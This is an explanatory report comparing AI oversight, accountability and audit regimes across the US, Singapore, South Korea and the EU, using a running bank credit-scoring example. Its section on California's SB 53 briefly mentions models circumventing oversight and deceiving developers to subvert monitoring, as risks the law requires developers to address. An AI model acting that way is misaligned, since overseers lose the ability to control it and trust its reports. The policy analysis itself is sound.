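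These reports are weak evidence about oversight. Veterans Affairs uses AI to help review colonoscopies and breast exams. A completed field in its report can show that it trained the doctors who use the system, but not that those doctors notice when the system misses a tumour. NASA's case is more informative because the agency's own inventory did not match a spokesperson's assurance, which implied that the monitoring was finished.

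Reclassification is harder to judge. Energy's two uses included Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and a general office assistant may well not be the principal basis for any important decision. Correcting an overcautious label is reasonable, but relabeling a use also takes much less work than testing, monitoring and appeals, so each reclassification needs an explanation that an outsider can check. A count of zero needs checking too. The Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses, and a federal watchdog later recommended that it establish policies for meeting the reporting requirements. Until it does, its zero could reflect poor record-keeping as easily as low-risk technology.

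Waivers were rare. In the clearest example, the Department of Energy waived the independent review of a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department classified the tool as not high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed a waiver.

The Department of Homeland Security has since given its chief AI officer a broader power. Its updated directive, which took effect in September 2026, lets the officer waive any of its requirements, including prohibitions, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). One prohibition covers improper large-scale monitoring or tracking of individuals. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the power comes with no independent review, public notice or expiry date.

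The directive does require waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so the conditions in M-25-21 should still apply when the department waives one of the seven minimum practices. They don't clearly apply when it waives one of its own prohibitions, which is where Bowman's criticism seems strongest. The usefulness of publication also depends on the department's willingness to publish. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, concluded that the department and its immigration enforcement agency had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

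Staffing may prove a bigger obstacle than classification. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said cuts made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). M-25-21 doesn't require a human in the loop for every decision, so an agency with too few staff could lawfully choose lighter oversight. It would then depend more on monitoring and appeals, which also need staff.

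### Singapore matches the human role to the harm

Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework*, which the government published in 2019 and revised in January 2020, gives organisations that deploy AI at scale a method for choosing how much a human should do. It describes three arrangements. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person acts. The second arrangement, a human "over the loop", is what other documents call "on the loop". With a human out of the loop, the system decides and nobody can override it while it does.

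An organisation chooses among these arrangements by estimating how severe and how probable the harm from a wrong decision would be. It can also consider whether the harm is reversible and whether involving a person is feasible. The framework plots severity and probability on a four-square grid but doesn't prescribe an arrangement for each square. A bank might reasonably put a person in the loop for mortgage refusals, because a family could lose a home they were about to buy. It might put a person over the loop for blocking suspicious card payments, because blocks have to happen within seconds and staff can undo them with a phone call. Suggesting a savings account to a customer needs no human oversight.

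This approach is more flexible than AESIA's general preference for validating each high-risk action in advance, and it works better for fast systems. The framework also acknowledges that some decisions don't justify a person's time. Its weakness is that the organisation makes both estimates, usually before it has much data. A bank that expects one wrong refusal in 1,000 may choose lighter oversight than one that expects one in 50. If the first bank never measures its errors, it won't find out if that choice was wrong. The framework does recommend monitoring, reviewing and tuning models after deployment, and the results ought to inform the choice of human role.

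The grid suits a system that makes one kind of decision. An AI agent plans a task and carries out many steps with tools such as email or a payment system, so it can take trivial and serious actions in quick succession. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority addressed this problem in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published on 22 January 2026. Under the framework, organisations should limit the risks in advance, make humans meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and enable end users to act responsibly.

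Under this second framework, people approve selected actions instead of every step. Organisations are to define checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. Unusual behaviour can also trigger a checkpoint, and users may set their own, such as for purchases above a certain price. Organisations should divide responsibility among the people who build, manage and use an agent, and address it in contracts with outside suppliers, but they remain accountable for what their agents do.

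Suppose a bank's agent takes 40 steps for each of 20,000 loan applications a month. That is 800,000 steps, more than anyone could review. If the bank required approval only before the agent sent a refusal or paid out a loan, and every application ended in one or the other, its staff would have 20,000 approvals to give. At three minutes each, these would take 1,000 hours, the work of nearly seven full-time employees. This is manageable only because the bank has decided that the other 39 steps don't need human approval. One of those steps is reading the tax form. If the agent misread it, the officer would see a plausible refusal and might not open the form to check.

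The framework notes that people may approve too readily. It recommends training reviewers to spot common failures and regularly auditing whether human oversight works. It also recommends monitoring agents after release and alerting people to anomalies. For the bank, that monitoring should include checking some of the steps that never reach a checkpoint. Like the earlier framework, it creates no penalties, but an organisation that neglects it can still break laws such as those on data protection.

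### South Korea requires supervision but rarely fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It covers businesses that develop AI and businesses that use it to provide products or services, so both the software firm and the bank would have duties. As in the EU, the strictest duties depend on how the AI is used. The Act defines "high-impact" AI as systems that may significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights in listed fields, including healthcare, energy, hiring and loan screening. A business has to check in advance whether its system qualifies, and it can ask the government to confirm.

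Article 34 requires businesses that provide high-impact AI, or products and services based on it, to:

- establish and operate a risk management plan,
- explain the system's results, main criteria and training data, as far as technically possible,
- protect users,
- have people manage and supervise the system, and
- keep documents that show what they did about safety and reliability.

Human supervision is therefore a legal duty in its own right, alongside risk management. But the article itself doesn't specify what a supervisor, such as a loan officer, must be able to do, whereas Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists five abilities. The Korean Act also has no separate duty, equivalent to the EU's post-market monitoring, that covers every high-impact system. A bank would presumably measure its scores as part of its risk management plan. The Korean Act does explicitly require operators of models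 trained with very large amounts of computing power to set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents.

The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly 20,000 dollars), a tiny fraction of the EU's maximum for breaching its high-risk requirements. A business can be fined for failing to tell users about certain AI, failing to appoint a required domestic representative, or ignoring a government order, but not directly for failing to supervise a high-impact system. The Ministry of Science and ICT would first have to investigate and order the bank to correct the violation, and could fine it only if it disobeyed.

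The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least one year before it imposes fines, so none should be due before late January 2027. South Korea's human supervision duty is in force almost two years before the EU's duty applies to listed uses, but the consequences of breaching it are much weaker. A large bank would probably worry more about a public investigation than about the fine.

### Frontier laws without a human in each decision

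California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, regulate developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Their heaviest duties fall on developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue. Neither law requires a person who can overrule individual outputs, which would be hard to provide at scale. If a model answered 10 million requests a day and a reviewer spent ten seconds on each, the developer would need almost 3,500 reviewers working eight-hour days.

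SB 53 requires the developer to publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms. "Oversight" here means the developer's controls over the model, which may be largely automated. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, so that someone inside the company can speak up if its published account is false.

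Incident reports give the state some information about what happens after release. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's limit is 72 hours. SB 53's definition of a critical incident includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer can report such an incident only if its monitoring detects the deception.

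Penalties reach 1 million dollars per violation in California. New York's limit is 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones. Both laws mostly let the developer decide which safeguards are adequate, though Illinois will add independent audits. Neither law would help the freelance translator, because a wrongly refused loan is far below the scale of harm they address. If the bank built its credit scorer on a frontier model, the model's developer could comply fully with both laws even if nobody at the bank checked any scores.

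The table compares the frameworks on the same five points.

| Framework | Binding? | Who must act | The human's task | What to monitor | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | No | Any organisation that adopts it | Whatever role the organisation defines | The system in production, users' input and appeals | No penalty |
| M-25-21 | Yes, for federal agencies | The agency and its chief AI officer | "Suitable" oversight, periodic review and appeals | Performance, adverse effects, and changes in the system, data or context | Stop using the system, unless the agency has a waiver |
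| Singapore, 2020 | No | Organisations that deploy AI | In, over or out of the loop, depending on the harm | Models after deployment | No penalty |
| Singapore, 2026 | No | Organisations that deploy AI agents | Approve actions at checkpoints | Agents' behaviour and whether human oversight works | No penalty |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | Businesses that develop AI or use it in products and services | Manage and supervise high-impact systems | Risks under the business's own plan; safety incidents for very large models | Government order, then a fine of up to 30 million won after the grace period |
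| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes | Developers of frontier models | No overseer for each decision | Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents | Civil penalties of up to 1 million dollars, or 3 million for repeat violations in New York |

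## Who is accountable for an AI system inside an organisation?

Usually several people are accountable, each for something different. The executive whose department builds or uses the system is accountable for its risks. A risk officer is accountable for checking that executive's work, an internal auditor for telling the board whether the checks are adequate, and the board for the whole arrangement. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out this division in detail, but only for developers of the most advanced models. If an organisation leaves the division vague, an employee with little power can be blamed.

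### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, described accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship in which someone has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and may face consequences. A complete answer to "who is accountable?" therefore covers who answers, to whom, for what, and with what consequence. "The head of lending is accountable for the credit scorer" covers only who answers and for what. The bank would have to add that the head of lending answers to the board's risk committee, and that the committee can cut their bonus or remove them.

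Responsibility for a task is narrower than accountability. An analyst at the bank may be responsible for producing a monthly chart of approval rates by occupation. If the chart is accurate and the head of lending ignores it, the head of lending has to explain why. Managers can delegate tasks, but they normally remain accountable for how they chose and supervised the people who do them.

Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or a penalty, which a court or authority can enforce. It often falls on a company rather than a person, and sometimes doesn't depend on fault. The head of lending could lose their job for a failure that nobody can sue over, while a manufacturer could owe damages even if all its employees were careful.

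People can't answer for a decision if they can't reconstruct how it was made. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. For example, when the bank's scoring system misread freelancers' tax forms, the software firm might have held the only log of the income figures. A contract that gives the bank access to such logs improves accountability more than adding another responsibility to someone's job description.

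### Four responsibilities in the EU's Code

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of general-purpose AI models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, one part of the code, covers models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the Act's obligations for these models.

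Measure 8.1 of the chapter divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. "Signatories" are the companies that have signed the Code.

| Responsibility | Definition | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | "Overseeing the Signatories' systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes and measures" | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
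| Ownership | "Managing systemic risks stemming from Signatories' models", including the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | "Supporting and monitoring" the company's work on assessing and reducing systemic risk | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products |
| Assurance | "Providing internal and, as appropriate, external assurance about the adequacy" of the processes and measures to the board or a similar body | Someone such as a chief audit executive, with an internal audit team |

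The last column describes a safe harbour. Under the Code, a company that adopts all four arrangements, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. It may choose other arrangements, but must then show that they define responsibilities clearly. Smaller companies can give the oversight role to one board member, and their boards can review the processes periodically instead of relying on an internal audit team.

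In Measure 8.1, "oversight" and "monitoring" refer to the company's processes rather than to a model's outputs. The chief risk officer monitors whether the research department tests its models properly. Measure 3.5, on post-market monitoring, covers tracking how a model behaves after release. A company could therefore satisfy Measure 8.1 even if nobody could overrule the model's outputs.

Two other measures are meant to make these roles effective. Measure 8.2 requires companies to give the people responsible for systemic risk suitable staff, money, information and computing power. Without computing power, a risk officer can't repeat the research department's tests. Measure 8.3 calls for companies to promote a healthy risk culture. Its suggested indicators include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who report risks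 to the authorities.

### One release decision

Suppose a developer is about to release a model. Under the developer's safety framework, the risk of cyberattacks is unacceptable without further safeguards if the model completes five out of ten simulated break-ins. The testers report that it completed three.

1. The head of research, who owns the risk, proposes to release the model on Tuesday.
2. The chief risk officer looks at how the testers worked and finds that they gave the model only an hour for each break-in. With a day for each, it completes six.
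3. The company can't proceed yet. As the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, signatories go ahead only if they determine that the risks are acceptable.
4. The head of research adds a filter that blocks requests to attack networks, and repeats the tests with people trying to get around it. The model now completes one break-in.
5. The board's risk committee asks why the original test was so short and whether the chief risk officer trusts the filter. It doesn't run any tests itself.
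6. Internal audit checks whether the company followed its own framework and whether the chief risk officer received the results in time. It reports to the committee.

The company must also give the AI Office, normally by the release date, a report that justifies its conclusion.

This works well when everyone agrees, but Measure 8.1 doesn't determine who prevails if the chief risk officer thinks the filter is too weak and the head of research wants to release anyway. The company decides who has to approve the report, so the chief risk officer could have a veto or only a chance to object. This seems to be the measure's most important gap, so it is worth checking whether a developer's framework fills it.

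If the company releases the model and an attacker uses it to cause serious, irreversible disruption to a power grid, the head of research has to manage the response. The company must send the AI Office an initial report within two days of learning that its model was involved. An authority can penalise the company, but the Code leaves any consequences for the head of research up to the company.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. But Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that developers still don't have to answer for their judgements about what "safe" means or when to stop testing, or disclose them as decisions. The one-hour limit on break-ins was one such judgement. The objection is slightly overstated for signatories of the Code, because Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of key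 decisions and give the information to the AI Office on request. However, they may wait for a request before compiling it, and the Code prescribes no common format, so the AI Office would still find it hard to compare developers' choices. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that makes such choices visible without dictating them.

### The Commission's study of Measure 8.1

On 28 October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how to interpret these measures. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. The study uses the usual methods of legal interpretation, which look at the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have practical effect.

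The method of interpretation can change the answer. Measure 8.1 lets a company assign assurance to "a relevant party", which, read literally, could include the head of research's deputy. But the surrounding text gives a chief audit executive and a head of internal audit as examples, which suggests someone more independent. The measure's purpose also supports this reading, since a board learns little from a deputy's assurance about their own boss's work.

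The study notes that the measures reflect best practices from other safety-critical industries. Looking to those industries is sensible because AI companies have had little time to develop their own practices. But a practice can be common even if no one has shown that it prevents accidents.

The study ends with priorities for implementing each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1 only. Restricting the checklist to that measure makes sense because an outsider can use an organisation chart to check whether the chief risk officer also runs a product, but not whether staff feel able to object to a release. The checklist creates no legal duties, though a signatory that departs from it should probably be ready to explain why to the AI Office.

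### The three lines model

Measure 8.1 closely resembles the "three lines" model, which many companies use to divide up risk management. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out how AI companies could adopt it, three years before the Commission published the Code. The lines are:

- **First line:** the managers and staff who run the business and manage its risks. At the bank, these include the head of lending and the loan officers.
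- **Second line:** specialists in risk and compliance who support, monitor and challenge the first line, such as a team that checks the scoring system's error rates.
- **Third line:** internal audit, which independently assesses the work of the other two.

The governing body, usually a board, sits above them. Under the 2020 version of the *Three Lines Model*, from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the governing body is accountable to stakeholders for overseeing the organisation. Management and internal audit each report to it, so an auditor who finds a problem in lending doesn't need the head of lending's permission to raise it. The IIA replaced this version on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, from the accounting firm CRI, reports that the new version also covers overlapping responsibilities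 and outsourcing. Outsourcing matters to a bank that buys its scores from a software firm, because the people who understand the model best may not work in any of the bank's three lines.

The model adds reporting lines that organisations can use even if they don't develop advanced AI. It also allows oversight and monitoring to have different chains of command. A loan officer who overrules the system's scores belongs to the first line and answers to the head of lending. If the analysts who count errors belong to the second line, they can report that loan officers have stopped disagreeing with the system, even if the head of lending doesn't want them to.

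Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who had heard of the model said their organisation followed it. But he found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. The evidence he did find is about internal audit. It includes a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, which compared business units within the same company. Managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units. The sample is small, though, and an audit may make managers feel safer without reducing risk.

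Critics say that first-line managers often gain more from profits than from caution, and that risk specialists may lack expertise or independence, or see only what the first line shows them. The Code addresses some of these problems by barring the chief risk officer from running research or products and by requiring access to information. It does less about another criticism, which Schuett quotes from Davies and Zhivitskaya: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". In the release example, the head of research might tolerate a weak test, expecting the chief risk officer to catch it, while the chief risk officer relies on the auditors.

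Audits may also come too late. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit could miss three releases. More frequent audits would slow down the development and safety teams, so they suggest varying the frequency. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date quickly, whereas decision rights and escalation procedures change less often. An annual audit might be enough to establish who can stop a release, but not whether a model's current filter works.

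### Article 17's accountability framework

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a documented quality management system. This must include "an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of the management and other staff" for every other element of the quality management system, including testing, data management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting. For example, a firm that sells a credit-scoring system to a bank would have to write down who updates the monitoring plan and who contacts the authority after a serious incident.

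Article 17 therefore connects people to specific legal duties, which the three lines model doesn't do. It will also bind far more companies than the Code, starting in December 2027 for systems with listed uses such as credit scoring. But it doesn't require the separation of roles that makes Measure 8.1 useful. At a small software firm, the same person could build a credit-scoring system, approve its tests and assure the directors that the tests were adequate.

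Article 17 also applies only to providers. A bank that buys a scorer needs no accountability framework under the Act, even though its managers decide how long officers spend on each file. If the bank builds its own scorer, it can meet most of the article by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. It must still meet the Act's own requirements for risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting.

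### When the overseer takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that naming a human overseer can make accountability worse. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame although a control room light had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

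Her cases show that this can happen, though not how often. It could happen at the bank. Suppose 12 loan officers sign 600 refusals of freelancers whose income the system has misread. Each officer has two minutes per file, and the screen shows the wrong income without the tax return. When a newspaper finds out, the bank announces that a human reviewed every decision and that it will discipline the 12 officers.

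The AI Act partly answers this question by placing its duties on the provider and the deployer, so an authority would pursue the software firm or the bank, not an officer. The bank's announcement could even count against it, because an investigator checking for the authority and support that Article 26(2) requires would ask what those reviewers could see and do. But the Act doesn't stop the bank from disciplining its staff, and it gives no specific protection to an officer who overrules the system more often than a manager wants.

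A fair inquiry would examine whether each person could have prevented the harm with the power, information and time they had. The officers mostly couldn't, but the head of lending could have allowed more time, the software firm could have displayed the tax return, and the risk team could have noticed the fall in approvals. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, an article on how the Act divides duties between companies, builds on similar principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. These principles also apply within a company, and by all four the head of lending is more accountable than any officer.

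An officer who has half an hour, the full file and the authority to say no, but signs without reading, should still be held accountable. Elish's objection applies when an organisation makes someone accountable without giving them the corresponding power.

Some financial regulators seem to be focusing on accountability at more senior levels. In May, Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board had suggested that overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. In line with this view, the Senior Managers Regime for British banks already lets regulators fine or ban a senior manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. This gives a head of lending covered by the regime a personal reason to ask whether two minutes per file is enough.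 Neither the Code nor the AI Act provides such a reason.

### What the revised Product Liability Directive changes

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. They still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it doesn't comply. Courts must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm they suffered. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a missing stop function could probably help an injured person's case.

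The directive also makes it harder for manufacturers to avoid liability by blaming an overseer. If a defective insulin pump gives a patient an overdose and a nurse misses the alarm, the manufacturer's liability to the patient stays the same, although national law may let the manufacturer recover some of the money from the hospital. But if the patient ignored the alarm, a court can reduce the compensation.

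None of this helps the freelance translator, because the directive covers death, injury, and damage to property and data, while a wrongly refused loan is a purely economic loss. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps and the case for new legislation with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. For now, the translator would have to rely on other law, such as the right to compensation under the GDPR.

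## What do auditors examine, and what evidence do they accept?

Auditors mostly examine whether an organisation has assigned people to oversee and monitor its AI systems, written procedures for them to follow, and kept records of their work. They usually accept policies, role descriptions, training records, logs and interviews as evidence. They rarely test whether overseers notice a wrong output, partly because the criteria they apply rarely require it.

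### Four kinds of examination

People use "audit" loosely for at least four examinations, which differ in their criteria, their independence and what they produce.

| Examination | Who does it | Criteria | Independence | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act | Usually the provider; an outside body for some systems | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14 | None, if the provider assesses itself | A declaration of conformity and the CE mark that EU product law requires |
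| Certification of a management system | A certification body | The standard ISO/IEC 42001 | A separate firm, though its client pays it | A certificate with a stated scope |
| Internal audit | The organisation's own auditors | Internal policies, laws and any standard the auditors choose | Separate from management, but on the same payroll | A report to the board, usually confidential |
| Public audit | A government audit office | Laws, government policy and good practice | Separate from the agency it examines | A public report to the legislature, with recommendations |

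A provider's assessment of its own product isn't strictly an audit, because nobody independent of the work takes part. Yet only this one of the four examinations has to cover the abilities listed in Article 14 for a particular system, so the examination with the most relevant criteria is usually the least independent. Public audit offices can publish embarrassing findings about an agency without its permission, but they mainly audit public bodies. One might examine the federal farm lender but would have little reason to examine a private bank.

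Suppose a scoring system has a fault in its override function. A loan officer changes a refusal to an approval, the screen confirms the change, and an overnight update restores the refusal. The software firm will find the fault during its conformity assessment only if a tester overrides a score and checks it again the next morning. A certification auditor might read the firm's procedure for testing overrides without trying one. The bank's internal auditors could find the fault by comparing officers' overrides with the letters sent to applicants. A public audit office could make the same comparison at the farm lender, but perhaps two years after the first wrong letter was sent.

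### What a management system certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews an organisation uses to govern its work on AI. Organisations can hire a certification body to check that they meet these requirements. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies, including what their auditors must know. This makes a certificate more credible, because a firm experienced in certifying factories may have no auditors who understand machine learning.

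Neither standard sets a pass mark for an individual AI system. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as process-oriented and notes that it doesn't specify how to verify compliance with the Act. European standards bodies have drafted a separate standard, prEN 18286, for the quality management system that the Act requires.

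A certificate is reasonable evidence that a software firm has defined who is responsible for its AI systems, assesses their risks and reviews its own procedures. A firm with no monitoring plans would probably struggle to get one. But the certificate doesn't show that a loan officer can overrule a particular credit score, or that officers notice which scores they should overrule. Certification auditors sample the firm's work, so they may never have examined the credit-scoring system. The firm also chooses the scope of its certificate and may leave out controls listed in the standard if it justifies doing so.

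A bank that receives a vendor's certificate should therefore ask for the certificate's scope and the vendor's statement of which controls it applies, and ask whether the auditors examined the credit scorer. Even good answers would cover only the vendor, not the bank's own officers or how long they have for each file.

### GAO's framework

One of the most detailed public guides to auditing AI comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sets out an accountability framework of 31 practices under four principles:

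- **Governance** has nine practices, including clear roles, a skilled workforce and a risk management plan specific to AI.
- **Data** has eight, on matters such as where the data came from, how reliable it is and whether it is biased.
- **Performance** has nine, which cover tests of each component and of the whole system.
- **Monitoring** has five, which cover the system's performance over time and whether the agency still needs it.

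GAO places human supervision under the performance principle, as practice 3.9, and treats monitoring as a separate principle. Roles and delegated authority fall under governance. An auditor checking whether an official at the farm lender can overrule a score therefore has to combine a performance practice, which covers the procedure, with a governance practice, which covers the official's authority. Treating supervision as part of performance is sensible because the quality of a lending decision depends on both the official and the score.

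For each practice, GAO gives auditors questions to ask, documents to collect and people to interview. The table paraphrases the parts closest to oversight and monitoring.

| Practice | A question to ask | Documents to collect | People to interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 Human supervision | How far has the agency followed its own supervision procedures? | Procedures, workload assessments, test plans, descriptions of the user experience | Developers, interface designers, programme managers, test users |
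| 4.1 Monitoring plans | Is monitoring frequent enough to manage performance? | Plans, schedules and tracking documents | Developers, quality engineers, programme managers, data scientists |
| 4.2 Drift | Does the acceptable range of drift rest on a risk assessment? | Plans that specify the range and how the agency set it | The same people |
| 4.3 Traceability | Did the agency record its results and what it did about them? | Monitoring results and logs of changes to the system | The same people |

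The workload assessment is the most useful document in the row on supervision. If it shows that each official has two minutes per file, an auditor can doubt the oversight before reviewing any decisions. Auditors also check whether the system gives people accurate information that they can interpret, and whether its tests covered realistic uses. The list of interviewees includes test users but oddly omits the officials who supervise the system every day. Auditors can and should interview these officials anyway, because they are the people most likely to know if a manager discourages overrides.

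GAO wants more supervision where an output could have significant consequences, for instance for someone's civil rights. A footnote adds another reason, from an expert at GAO's forum who said that current tests may not give enough confidence in a system's robustness. In that case, an agency could rely on the system less, re-engineer it or supervise it heavily. Relying on heavy supervision is risky if nobody has tested the supervisors either, and an agency that can't measure how often its system fails will also find it hard to know how many failures its staff should be catching.

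The monitoring practices are easier to audit because they produce numbers. GAO distinguishes two kinds of drift. Data drift is a change in the statistical properties of the inputs compared with the training data. The misread tax forms would have caused data drift by cutting freelancers' average recorded income by about three quarters. Model drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and predictions. A recession could cause model drift if borrowers began to default at incomes that once predicted repayment.

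An agency should decide in advance how much drift it will accept, and an auditor can then compare the measurements with that range. Suppose the farm lender had set a limit of 10% for changes in average recorded income within any occupation. A reported fall of 75% would clearly breach that limit, and the log of changes would show whether anyone acted on it. How often to monitor depends on the system. For example, GAO says that software for recognising images of an object may need less frequent checks than software for detecting phishing, because phishing tactics change more than the appearance of objects does.

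Auditors can choose which of the framework's practices to assess, and their choice affects the result. OrangeSlices' *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* reports on an earlier GAO audit of a Department of Homeland Security system that detects personal information. GAO chose 11 practices and found that the department had fully implemented four, implemented five to varying degrees and not implemented two. This result is hard to compare with another agency's unless the auditors chose the same 11 practices.

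### Guides for internal and European auditors

The Institute of Internal Auditors updated its *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework* in 2024. The framework follows the institute's three lines model, covering governance, management and internal audit in turn. This structure suits internal auditors, who have to tell the board whether each group is doing the work it is responsible for.

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom took a more technical approach in their joint paper *Auditing machine learning algorithms*. The paper covers a system from project management and data through model development to use. GAO cites its advice to test accuracy separately for each demographic group, since a model can be accurate on average and still make most of its errors about one group.

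At the bank, an auditor following the internal auditors' framework would probably ask who was responsible for noticing that the tax form had changed, and whom that person reported to. One following the European paper would be more likely to run old and new forms through the software and compare the incomes it extracted. The technical test would find the fault faster, but it requires access to the system and someone who can run it. The organisational questions would do more to prevent the next fault, which may not involve tax forms. ISO/IEC 42001 is closer to the internal auditors' approach, and ISO/IEC 42006 governs only the certifiers, so neither replaces a test of the software.

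### Three recent public audits

Three audits from 2025 and 2026 show how public auditors apply such criteria. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) examined the Australian Taxation Office. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) examines traffic cameras and a chatbot. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* report of 14 October 2026 covers the US Department of Defense.

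| | Australian tax office | Queensland transport department | US Department of Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Governance of AI; closer review of 14 models | Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras; the QChat assistant for staff | Responsible AI guidance; a survey on 10 uses |
| Main criteria | Government frameworks, the office's own policies and ISO/IEC 42001 | The state's AI governance policy | The department's own guidance |
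| Monitoring | No evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for the 14 models | No adequate controls to monitor the use of QChat | Three of 10 respondents didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor outputs |
| Human oversight | Specific training materials for users of one model | People review possible offences; the department hadn't assessed how well its safeguards work | Nine of 10 components had set up oversight bodies or begun to |
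| Recommendations | Seven | Seven, including two for the transport department alone | Two for the department, plus a matter for Congress to consider |
| Response | Agreed to all | Agreed to all | Agreed to both |

The tax office had 43 of its own models in production in May 2024. ANAO closely examined the 14 that the office had deployed since July 2023 and concluded that the office's arrangements were "partly effective". The office had technical performance metrics for one of the 14. It told the auditors that metrics were difficult to develop for ten others, which looked for patterns in data without labelled answers. Missing labels do make technical performance harder to measure, but they don't explain why the office also had no evidence on whether the models raised revenue or saved staff time.

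The office's approval records were much more complete. All 14 models had documented approval from the business side, and 12 had signed memos confirming that they ran successfully. But ANAO also looked for tests by the intended users and benchmarks that a model had to reach before deployment, and the office could show neither for any of the 14. In two cases, it hadn't separated the people who built a model from those who deployed it.

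Two models flag tax returns with doubtful claims for work expenses. The office reported that officers adjusted at least one claim after a review in 97.86% of closed cases for one model and 99.60% for the other. These "strike rates" can't show how much the models help, because the regular reports contained no baseline from before the models were introduced. They are also ambiguous evidence about oversight, because officers may have just trusted the flags. The office could test this by hiding the flags from officers in a sample of cases.

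ANAO recommended, among other things, that the office define who is accountable for each model and complete the ethics assessments that 74% of its models lacked in August 2024. During the audit, the office told staff to introduce peer review and six-monthly reviews. It planned to have a common approach to monitoring by December 2026, two and a half years after ANAO assessed the 14 models.

The Queensland audit dealt more directly with human review of individual outputs. According to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*, the cameras' software reduced the number of cases that people have to review by 98%. Reviewers can clear a driver whom the software wrongly flagged, but they won't see offences that it missed. This is a reasonable design, since fining an innocent driver is worse than missing a guilty one. How well it protects drivers depends on how often reviewers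 reject a wrong flag. The Queensland Audit Office concluded that the department still had to assess whether its arrangements for the cameras, including human review, were complete and effective.

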